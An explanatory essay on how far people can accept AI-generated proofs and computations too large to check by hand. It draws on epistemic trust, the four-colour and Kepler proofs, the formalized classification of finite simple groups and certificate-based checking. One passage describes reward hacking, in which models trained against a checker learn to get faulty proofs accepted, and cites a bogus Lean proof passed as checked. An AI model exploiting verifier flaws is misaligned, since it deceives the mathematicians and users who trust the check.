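# When humans should accept AI results that no one can check by hand

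## What it means to accept a result without checking it yourself

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, computer programs and research reports that are too long or too numerous for people to check line by line. Anyone who wants to use one must decide whether to accept it, which here means treating it as settled for a stated purpose without having read it through. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since 1976, when a computer carried out part of a famous proof that nobody could redo by hand.

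On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that can be done one after another and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, and the classification is the complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about four years to finish, so nobody has read it.

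A program checked all of it and found no invalid step. Is a mathematician who has read neither the 15,000 pages nor the 43.1 million lines justified in treating the list of groups as complete, and if so, on what grounds?

### Believing, using and acting

What it means to accept a result depends partly on what the mathematician wants to do. A person can believe the result is true, use it in further work, or act on it, for instance by paying out a prize or running a program. These usually go together, but a person can do one without the others.

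The Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification, is an example. While translating the literature into Lean, the Axiom team found 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most substantial of which concerned this theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, reports that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The team proved it by another route, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe in an accompanying paper, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Mathematicians who had believed the theorem were therefore right, and those who had cited it in their own proofs introduced no error by doing so. But anyone who had used the faulty argument to prove something similar would have repeated the mistake.

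People can also use a result while doubting it. Daniel Gorenstein, one of the leaders of the classification project, announced in 1983 that it was complete. Mathematicians closed a key gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof, according to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In those 21 years a cautious author could still write "if the classification is complete, then the following holds". Such a conditional theorem stays correct even if its assumption turns out to be false, though it may then be of no use. A hole in the classification could affect many later results, as 韩 (2026) notes in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

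Believing a result is often not enough reason to act on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The winner must publish in a peer-reviewed journal and then wait two years for objections, according to Vice's *A mathematician may have just solved a 160-year-old $1 million problem*, a report on a proof that Michael Atiyah announced in a lecture. Atiyah argued there that he deserved the prize, but many of his colleagues had reservations about the proof. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system released a 17-million-line proof of the same hypothesis. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Someone can share that confidence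 completely and still see no reason for the institute to pay early, since waiting does little harm and a wrong payment is hard to take back.

People can also act on a result without believing it. Suppose an AI system reports a security flaw in a company's server and supplies a fix. If the fix is harmless and easy to undo, the company may sensibly install it that night even while thinking the report is probably mistaken.

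### Trust among people

Relying on work that one has not checked was normal long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig began with beliefs he held without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburetor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

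Suppose person A has evidence for a claim, and person B has none but has good reasons to think that A carried out the inquiry that would produce it. Hardwig held that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could not understand the evidence. It would be strange to call such beliefs irrational, because the members of a society would then become less rational as the society learned more and each of them could check a smaller share of what they believed.

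B's reasons are odd, though, because they are about A and add nothing to the case for p. The chain can be longer, as when B relies on C's opinion that A is competent. Hardwig insisted that the chain must end with someone who has the evidence for p.

Hardwig found the same structure inside science. One of his examples is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors about short-lived "charmed" particles. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and about 50 more collecting data. It then split into five groups to go through more than two million photographs, and isolated 47 of the events it was looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was produced, and none of them could have made the changes in theory that the result might require. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community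 knows it and no single member does.

Hardwig argued in a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), that in most disciplines, people who refuse to trust their colleagues cannot have the best evidence for their beliefs. This trust is partly in the colleagues' character, because they have to be honest and careful as well as competent. Rolin draws on this paper in *Trust in Science* to explain that scientists work in teams because collecting and analyzing the evidence takes too long or costs too much for one person. Mathematicians work alone more often but depend on each other just as heavily. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck": no researcher can verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

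Other philosophers, including Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, have replied that such trust is less blind than Hardwig claimed. People who take an expert's word usually have indirect evidence for it, such as the same report from other experts or the expert's record of successful predictions. Susann Wagenknecht studied two research groups and found scientists looking for such evidence about their collaborators.

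This disagreement matters in practice when the expert is a machine. If trust rests on character, it is unclear whether an AI system can earn it at all. The account based on track records and confirmation seems more useful here, because people can gather both for an AI system as they would for a person. However, a good record on problems people could check may be weak evidence of how well the system does on problems they cannot.

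### What changes when the producer is an AI

Hardwig's chain of trust had to end with a person who held the evidence. In the physics team, each part of the work had such a person. The classification has them too, in a way, because specialists wrote the original articles. When an AI system proves a new theorem largely by itself, there may be no such person, and then the community cannot hold the evidence collectively either.

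Hardwig remarked that a speaker's bias or bad faith matters a great deal to laymen but much less to the speaker's peers, because peers can test the argument itself. But peers can't check millions of lines of code by hand, so they have to ask where the result came from, just as laymen do.

The amount of material makes those questions harder to answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but it counts only the errors that somebody noticed. Sometimes one person lacks the computing power even to run a check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he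 would not vouch for anything until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who otherwise welcome the technology, warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that a badly run rush to put all of mathematics into formal code would probably do lasting damage.

Errors are also harder to spot in AI-written arguments. A weak human manuscript often has visible flaws, such as inconsistent notation or a well-known difficulty that the author never mentions, and referees use these to decide where to look closely. Language models write smoothly whether or not the argument is sound, so polished writing is weaker evidence of a careful author than it used to be.

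According to the University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust*, trusting a scientist means trusting that the person is both knowledgeable and truthful. Reputation gives scientists a reason to be truthful, since they can lose their careers if colleagues catch them in a fraud. An AI system has no career to lose, but the company behind it has a reputation to protect, which gives people some reason to trust its results. However, a company that publishes hundreds of papers in a day may not have read them closely.

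Training can teach a model to get wrong results past a checker. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. If the check has a flaw, wrong attempts that exploit the flaw score as well as correct ones, and training encourages both. Researchers call this reward hacking. Even proof checkers have such flaws. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding these flaws. However, Breitner (2026), a programmer who builds proof checkers for Lean, reports no case in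 *Riemann con leche* of an agent trying to exploit one unless someone had explicitly asked it to. Checkers used to need only to catch honest mistakes, but they should now also withstand a deliberate search for their flaws.

### Proofs that a program can check

In ordinary mathematics, a proof is an argument that shows competent readers that a statement follows from things they already accept. Authors leave out the steps that such readers can fill in. A simple example of a proof is the argument that, for any two statements p and q, if "p and q" is true, then "q and p" is true. If p and q both hold, then q holds and p holds, so "q and p" is true.

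The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves the same theorem in Lean in several ways. One of them, slightly rewritten, takes two lines:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and gives its formal statement, a claim in a computer language with one exact meaning. It introduces p and q as arbitrary propositions and h as a proof of "p and q" (the sign ∧ means "and"), then gives the conclusion, "q and p", after the last colon. The second line is the formal proof, a proof detailed enough for a program to check every step against fixed rules and axioms. It reverses the two halves of h, putting h.right, which proves q, before h.left, which proves p. Without the swap, Lean would reject the file because h.left would be where a proof of q is required.

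Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write formal proofs and have them checked. It is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026); others include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. When an AI system translates ordinary mathematics into formal statements and proofs, as Axiom's agents did, the process is called autoformalization. The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for a check to be reliable, including the kernel.

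This design is attractive because the proof can come from anywhere. *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian's (2026) notes to a lecture at MIT, describes a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and relates it to a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple procedure confirm a result without repeating the work that found it. For example, someone who claims that 8,051 is not prime can supply the factors 83 and 97. Finding them takes some searching, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication, whoever found them. A formal proof does the same job for a theorem. In Hardwig's terms, B now needs good reasons to trust the checker instead of A, and still has to know what the theorem says. The check covers only correctness. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as the mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarked to the Simons Foundation, but people have to decide what is interesting.

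A proof is surveyable if it is short and clear enough for a competent person to read and check in full. The two lines above meet this standard, unlike Axiom's 43.1 million. A proof assistant helps most when a statement is surveyable but its proof is not. The formal statement of the classification falls between surveyable and unsurveyable because it depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. A patient specialist could read those, but as of November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups.

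### The order of the work

A person deciding whether to accept such a result should first settle how sure they need to be for this purpose, given how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. It is better to do this before looking at any evidence, because once a check has passed, it is tempting to lower the standard to whatever that check established.

The next step is to establish exactly what is being claimed, because even a successful check of the wrong claim is worth little. For a theorem, this means finding the formal statement and comparing it with the one in the paper. Xena reports that of the 290 results in the OpenAI release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. For a program, the formal statement is a specification, an exact description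 of what the program should do. A research finding or a legal argument may allow nothing more exact than a carefully worded sentence, which limits every later step.

The person deciding whether to accept a result can run the check or leave it to someone with a large enough computer. If there is more than one check, they should also judge how independent the checks are. Breitner explains that Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. Repeating a computation or check with separately written software is called independent reimplementation. Agreement between two checks is weaker evidence than it seems if both make the same mistake on the same case, perhaps because both programmers misread the same rule.

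It makes sense to decide only after this, and the decision applies only to the purpose for which the standard was set. A group theorist might reasonably cite the classification today based on the Lean proof, but still want a specialist to read the definitions before relying on that code for a fact about one of the exceptional groups.

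## How mathematics came to accept proofs too long to read

In 1976 mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof about map coloring that nobody could read in full. In 1852 Francis Guthrie had noticed, while coloring the counties of England, that four colors were enough to give neighboring counties different colors, and he asked whether this holds for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that it does. His proof was short enough for any mathematician to read, but it misled people until 1890, when Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it, as Wilson recounts in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (2016).

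### How the four-color proof works

Mathematicians kept using Kempe's strategy after they found his mistake. If some maps needed five colors, there would be a smallest one, meaning one with the fewest countries. (We need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner.) An unavoidable set is a list of configurations, or arrangements of countries, such that every map contains at least one. A configuration is reducible if every four-coloring of the rest of the map extends to it, perhaps after swapping some colors. The smallest five-color map cannot contain a reducible configuration, because the rest of the map has fewer countries and so needs at most four colors, and that coloring would extend to the whole map. An unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible therefore proves the theorem.

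Kempe's own set consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbors. Three neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one free. With four neighbors, Kempe could free a color by swapping two colors in part of the map. With five he made two swaps at once, and Heawood showed that this does not always work.

Mathematicians then looked for larger configurations to replace the five-sided country. To prove that a list is unavoidable, Heinrich Heesch invented a method that Haken later named discharging. Wilson illustrates it with a small list from 1904, which contains every country with fewer than five sides, a pair of adjacent pentagons, and a pentagon next to a hexagon. Suppose a map contains none of these. Each country with k sides is assigned a charge of 6 − k, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula, which relates the numbers of countries,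 borders and corners, forces the total to be 12. Each pentagon then gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbors, all of which have at least seven sides, and ends at zero. A heptagon would need six pentagons around it to end above zero, but two of those would have to be adjacent, which this map doesn't allow. Larger countries also stay below zero. No country now has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible. Every map must therefore contain something on the list.

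Testing whether a configuration is reducible means checking the possible colorings of the ring of countries around it. George Birkhoff did this in 1913 for a diamond of four pentagons. Its ring has six countries and 31 essentially different colorings. Of these, 16 extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after color swaps. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colorings, far too many to check by hand for hundreds of configurations.

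### The 1976 computation and the proofs that replaced it

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed a suitable set in June 1976. They built it by hand, with 487 rules for moving charge and about 10,000 neighborhoods of countries to examine. Their programs, partly the work of the graduate student John Koch, tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility in about 1,200 hours of computer time. If a configuration took longer than a fixed limit, 90 minutes on one of their machines, they dropped it and found substitutes. Appel wrote on the department's blackboard, "Modulo careful checking it appears that four colors suffice." Their preprint listed 1,936 configurations, and the version published in December 1977 had 1,482. (Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, gives 1,476.)

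According to *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017), Appel recalled an early talk at Berkeley where the audience's doubts differed by age. People over forty could not believe a proof by computer, and those under forty could not believe one with 700 pages of hand calculation.

The younger group had the better reason to worry. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month on those 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typographical. She corrected all but about fifty herself, and the rest took five days to repair. The easy repairs reassured Haken, because a configuration that turned out not to be reducible could be replaced with others. That is a good argument about isolated slips, but it is less reassuring about a mistake in the discharging procedure, which could mean that whole classes of maps contain none of the configurations on the list.

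The journal chose Frank Allaire to referee the computer part. He had worked on the problem with his own programs and had been close to a proof himself, and Haken considered Allaire's reducibility methods much better than his own. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, reports that Allaire produced a separate computer proof in late 1977, with a stronger discharging method that needed less machine time. The hand part had no comparable second version. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, checked about 40 percent of it in the year he had for his master's thesis. He found an error that took Haken two weeks to correct, and rumors spread that the whole proof had failed.

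Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem in the 1990s and gave up after a week. They then spent a year on their own proof, published in 1997, which used 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules. They trusted computers more than people to check long lists of cases, so they used a computer for the discharging as well, which took about 13,000 lines in a formal language. A person could read any one line, but Thomas admitted that he and his coauthors lacked the persistence to read them all.

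Two of Thomas's students each rechecked half of this proof with other programs, and one of them rewrote the discharging check in a different programming language. Gašper Fijavž, a student of the mathematician Bojan Mohar, confirmed both halves with his own programs. A mistake in one person's code could hardly explain all of these results. Thomas conceded that the compiler (the software that turns a program into machine instructions) and the hardware still had to be "taken on faith", but he thought the same computer error on every machine was far less likely than a human error in the same amount of case-checking.

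In September 2004 Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt with a formal proof in Coq (now Rocq). He defined "map" and "four-colorable" from first principles and formalized the 1997 argument, with the same 633 configurations, in about 60,000 lines. He also proved in Coq that the procedure for testing reducibility is correct, so nobody had to trust a separate program for that step.

### Did the computer turn a proof into an experiment?

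The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the Appel–Haken proof had changed what a mathematical proof is. In Secco and Pereira's reconstruction, he began with three features of ordinary proofs: they convince people, they are surveyable, and someone could in principle write them out formally. The four-color proof was convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, because no person could check the reducibility calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians relied on a computer for those calculations, and confidence in a computer rests on facts about how the machine and its program behave. Tymoczko concluded that the four-color theorem was the first that anyone knew a posteriori, meaning partly from experience instead of by reasoning alone. Mathematics would then use experiments, and its theorems would no longer be more certain than the best results of natural science.

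Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how it is checked. He argued that a proof only a machine can follow is no more a new kind of proof than a good mathematician's proof that a student cannot follow. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that calculation has an empirical side but denied that this was new, because sums done on paper have one too. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but pointed out that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's.

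Tyler Burge gave a more radical reply in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), denying that knowledge gained by relying on a computer has to be empirical. Someone who reads a proof in a book needs eyesight to see the page and memory to retain the earlier lines. These only give the reader access to the evidence for the theorem, and facts about them are not part of that evidence. Burge held that seeing a computer's output can work in the same way.

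Burge thought the support for the belief comes from the general principle that a person is entitled to accept what is intelligible and presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He took an intelligible message to be a sign of a rational source, which for a computer's message includes the people who designed and programmed the computer. He thought people can know this principle without relying on experience, so a belief that rests on it can also be a priori. He did not claim that such beliefs are certain. "A priori" describes where the support comes from, and a priori support can be weak or mistaken.

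Tymoczko was right that confidence in these results depends partly on facts about machines, as Thomas's remark about compilers shows. His conclusion about certainty has held up less well. Most of the errors found in the four-color work were in the parts done by hand, and the later proofs became more convincing as computers did more of the work. If a theorem becomes empirical whenever no single person can check its proof, then the classification of finite simple groups was already empirical in the 1980s, though people had done almost all of the proof themselves.

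Burge's principle explains why a student who reads in a textbook that four colors suffice is not running an experiment, but it is less useful to someone with a lot at stake. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer center at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found a configuration that would prove the whole theorem if it was reducible in a certain sense. Heesch, who was visiting that day, recognized it from his own list of configurations reducible in that sense. By Burge's principle, Shimamoto was entitled to believe him. Shimamoto still asked for a new check, and 26 hours of computing showed that the configuration was not reducible in that sense.

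Burge's entitlement also lapses when there is a specific reason for doubt. There is such a reason when an AI system was rewarded in training for passing a checker, because it may have learned to get faulty proofs accepted. Confidence then has to come from evidence about the checker, including how well it resists such attempts. That evidence is empirical, as Tymoczko would have expected, though it may still be very strong.

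### The Kepler conjecture: referees who could not finish

By the late 1990s mathematicians were more used to computers in proofs, but journals still had no good way to judge such proofs. Johannes Kepler had conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

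The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to continue. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) explains that the proof was hard to check because much of it is a large number of inequalities with little internal structure. A referee who has checked a hundred of them has learned little about the next one.

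The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, which concentrated on the part written for human readers, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006. The *Annals* editors also adopted a policy that, in such cases, referees would check the human part of a proof in the usual way and, for the computer part, examine what the authors had done to prevent errors. This was a reasonable way to get important work into print, but it left readers with less assurance about the computer part than about the rest.

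Hales wanted more than 99 percent certainty, so in January 2003 he announced the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof of the whole Kepler conjecture. The team finished in August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the proof took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) describes a main statement that reduces the conjecture to three heavy computations. An ordinary processor could check the main statement in about five hours, but the hardest computation, the inequalities, took about 5,000 processor-hours.

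While preparing a clearer version of the proof for formalization, the team found a gap in one argument of the published proof. They repaired it in the 2009 paper, along with a list of smaller errors. The theorem was correct, but none of the referees, who had been 99 percent sure of the proof, had reported the gap.

### The finite simple groups: a human proof with the same problem

The classification of finite simple groups shows that a proof can become too long to check even without computers. Estimates of its length vary, and Scientific American reported in 2015 that some put it closer to 10,000 pages than 15,000. One early step, the 1963 paper by Walter Feit and John Thompson, fills 255 pages. Individual specialists understood large parts of the proof, but readers outside the field had to take their word that the parts fitted together. *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) treats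 the proof as a case study in the roles of trust and consensus.

The gap that remained after Gorenstein's 1983 announcement tested that trust. It concerned the "quasithin" groups, which needed separate treatment. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript about them but never finished or published it. In a 2003 interview, the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre complained that specialists had told him this was not a gap, only something not yet written up. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of new work, and another correction followed in 2008. The theorem survived, as the specialists had expected, but outsiders who took "complete" in 1983 to mean that a full written proof existed were wrong for two decades.

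A computer check seemed far away until the autumn of 2026. In early September, 韩 reported that a team based at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize four important theorems leading to the classification, in about 994,000 lines. Yuan Zhou, a member of the team, said formalizing the full classification was still a very long way off. Axiom released its complete formalization less than eight weeks later.

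Most of the problems were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions. 机器之心 describes two of the more serious ones. In one, a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's own work stated that two quantities are always equal, but the agents found a group for which one quantity is 1 while the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the lemma, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

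The other problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Walter assumed that a certain operation, applied to groups from a particular family, always yields simple groups from the same family. The agents applied it to a group in the family and got one outside it. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and an idea that Solomon had published in 1976 led to another route. After the formalization was finished, the company's mathematicians found a shorter route using the older methods.

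Specialists had missed a false step for forty years. The formal proof is better evidence that the steps are valid, but Axiom's public code lists its review status as self-assessed, and outside specialists still have to read the definitions.

### Pythagorean triples: 200 terabytes with a certificate

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek answered a question about whole numbers with what was then the largest proof ever produced. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest. Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every positive whole number can be colored red or blue so that no such triple is all one color. The three researchers showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

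It is easy to check that the first 7,824 numbers can be colored so that every triple contains both colors. The researchers published such a coloring, and a short program can confirm it by going through the triples. Proving that the first 7,825 numbers cannot be colored this way requires ruling out all 2<sup>7825</sup> colorings. The researchers wrote the problem as a list of simple constraints, two for each triple: not all red, and not all blue. They split it into about a million smaller problems and gave these to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a way to satisfy all the constraints or shows that none exists. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

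While it ran, the solver wrote down the new constraints it derived. A much simpler program can check most of these one at a time by assuming that the constraint is broken and following the forced consequences. For example, if 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red because 5, 12 and 13 form another triple. If the consequences lead to a contradiction, the constraint is correct and the checker can use it from then on. The last entry in the record is a plain contradiction, which means no coloring works.

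The full record came to almost 200 terabytes. The researchers checked all of it and released a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone with enough computing power can rebuild the record and check it. In the late 1980s, a computer search had ruled out a projective plane of order 10 (a particular arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines), but it left no such record.

The checker might still have had a bug, or the list of constraints might not have matched the original question. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp dealt with both doubts in 2017. They stated the problem in Coq and proved that the constraints express it correctly and that the shortcuts based on symmetry are valid. They then checked the result with a program they had proved correct.

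### How long acceptance took

The acceptance of any of these results is hard to date exactly because different people needed different amounts of evidence. The dates of the announcements and formal proofs give a rough measure.

| Result | Announced | Formal proof | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-color theorem | 1976 | 2004 | 28 |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 |
| Finite simple groups | 1983 | 2026 | 43 |
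| Pythagorean triples | 2016 | 2017 | 1 |

Many mathematicians believed and used the first three results long before there were formal proofs. The doubters accepted them when someone replaced the part they could not read with something they could check in another way, such as a proof with fewer cases, a second program or a formal proof. The Pythagorean triples result was accepted fastest because the solver's output was already in a form that other programs could check.

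In all four cases the theorem survived every correction. That is encouraging, but experts already had good reasons to believe these results, and people rarely spend 20 work-years formalizing something they expect to be false. Other confident claims about the four-color problem failed, including Kempe's proof and the one based on Shimamoto's configuration. The record is therefore weaker evidence about a new AI-written proof that nobody has yet examined or used.

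Most of the delay in the table came from the labor of writing formal proofs, and AI has now removed much of that labor. Flyspeck and the Axiom project were both very large formalizations, but Flyspeck took more than eleven years and the Axiom project took 24 days.

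## How sure to be, and what evidence to ask for

The referees of the Kepler proof were 99 percent certain it was correct when they stopped checking. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm acting on a false result would do, compared with the benefit of acting on a true one.

### Setting the bar

Suppose that acting on a result gains B if the result is true and costs C if it is false, both compared with leaving it alone. If the result is true with probability p, acting on it brings pB − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, and adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C. The rule is therefore to accept when

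p > C/(B + C)

Suppose a graduate student is deciding whether to try an AI-proved lemma in her own work. If the lemma is true, it saves her a week, and if it is false, she wastes a week before she notices. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, it makes sense to try the lemma if she thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to be true, so 60 percent is enough.

Suppose a company could replace a working part of its payment system with a faster AI-written version. A correct replacement saves $10,000 and a faulty one costs $990,000, so the company should be more than 990,000/1,000,000, or 99 percent, sure the code is correct before accepting it. If it is only 95 percent sure, accepting would lose $40,000 on average. Besides accepting or rejecting the code, the company can pay for a better check. A perfect check would let it save the $10,000 in the 95 percent of cases where the code is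 correct and avoid the loss in the others, so the check is worth up to $9,500.

### Where the rule strains

Usually nobody knows p. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution, written in Lean, to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. A reader of *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, asked how certain the Lean check alone should make people. Another reader replied that bugs in Lean seem to matter only in examples built to exploit them, and that a wrongly translated problem statement is a more likely fault. That advice is useful but doesn't include a number. Retraction rates, such as the one for OpenAI's 722 papers, help only a little because they leave out unnoticed errors.

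A range of probabilities is often enough to decide whether to accept a result. Someone who thinks a result is 80 to 97 percent likely to be correct can accept it where the threshold is 50 percent and refuse it where the threshold is 99 percent. They need to find out more only if the threshold falls inside the range, such as at 90 percent.

The rule also compares acting now with never acting, which is the wrong comparison when the harm is permanent and waiting loses little. Suppose an AI system reports that a compressed copy of an archive has lost nothing, and the owner could save on storage by deleting the originals. Deleting them next month would save nearly as much, and by then someone might have found a problem with the copy. Treating the loss of the archive as infinitely bad would raise the bar to 100 percent, which no evidence could meet. It is more practical to lower C, for instance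 by keeping one backup on a cheap disk.

The hardest case is a result that many others will build on. If a theory depends on 100 results that are each 99 percent likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent. The first person to accept a result also tends to consider only how an error would harm them, although most of the harm would fall on people who use the result later. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, had 266,437 theorems in March 2026, according to Freer and Subramanian. If one in a thousand were wrong, about 266 theorems would be false, and in a formal system a single accepted falsehood can be enough to prove any statement. Accepting a result into a shared library therefore requires much stronger evidence than a student needs to try out an idea.

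### Hard to find, easy to check

Sometimes meeting a very high standard of evidence takes very little work. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose you want to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can confirm that they are all friends by looking up 44,850 pairs.

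The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in early December 2026, though Fortnow believes the answer is no. People don't need to know the answer to check a result, because a list of 300 people who are all friends with one another is equally easy to confirm either way.

Factoring is another example. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, and the RSA challenge numbers are products published for people to try to factor. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit challenge number, which Weis found on 19 September 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or 30 years of work for one graphics processor. Each factor has 135 digits,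 so multiplying them by the school method to check the result takes 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop does in a fraction of a millisecond.

Readers can do part of this check themselves. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, and the product of those endings is 286,485,269,391. Its last six digits, 269391, are also the last six digits of RSA-896. A random mistake would pass this test about one time in a million. But a forger could easily choose two numbers with suitable endings, so only the full multiplication protects against cheating.

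Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* reports that Eric Lu credited "good old pencil and paper" in his post announcing the factors of the previous record number, RSA-260, earlier that month. Readers could doubt that account and still accept the factors, because they could check them by multiplying. Multiplying Weis's factors likewise does not confirm that Claude helped to find them.

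### A random test for a matrix product

Some answers are too large to check completely in a reasonable time, but a random test can still give a known level of confidence. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers) in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a program reports that the product of matrices X and Y is Z. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test this without redoing the multiplication.

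The tester tosses a coin for each column to make a random list r of zeros and ones. They multiply Y by r, then multiply X by the result, and separately multiply Z by r. Each of these three steps multiplies a matrix by a list, so together they take at most three million multiplications. The two final lists always agree if Z is correct, so any difference proves that Z is wrong.

For example, let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let Y have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the program reports 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), multiplying r by Y and then the result by X gives (22, 50), while multiplying r by the reported matrix gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), so the check misses the error.

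A wrong answer passes the test at most half the time. If Z is wrong, subtracting it from the true product gives a matrix of errors with at least one nonzero entry, d. The test misses the error only if multiplying this matrix by r gives zero in every row, including d's row. Once the tester has tossed every coin except the one that multiplies d, changing that last coin from 0 to 1 changes the row's total by d, so at most one of the two outcomes can make the total zero.

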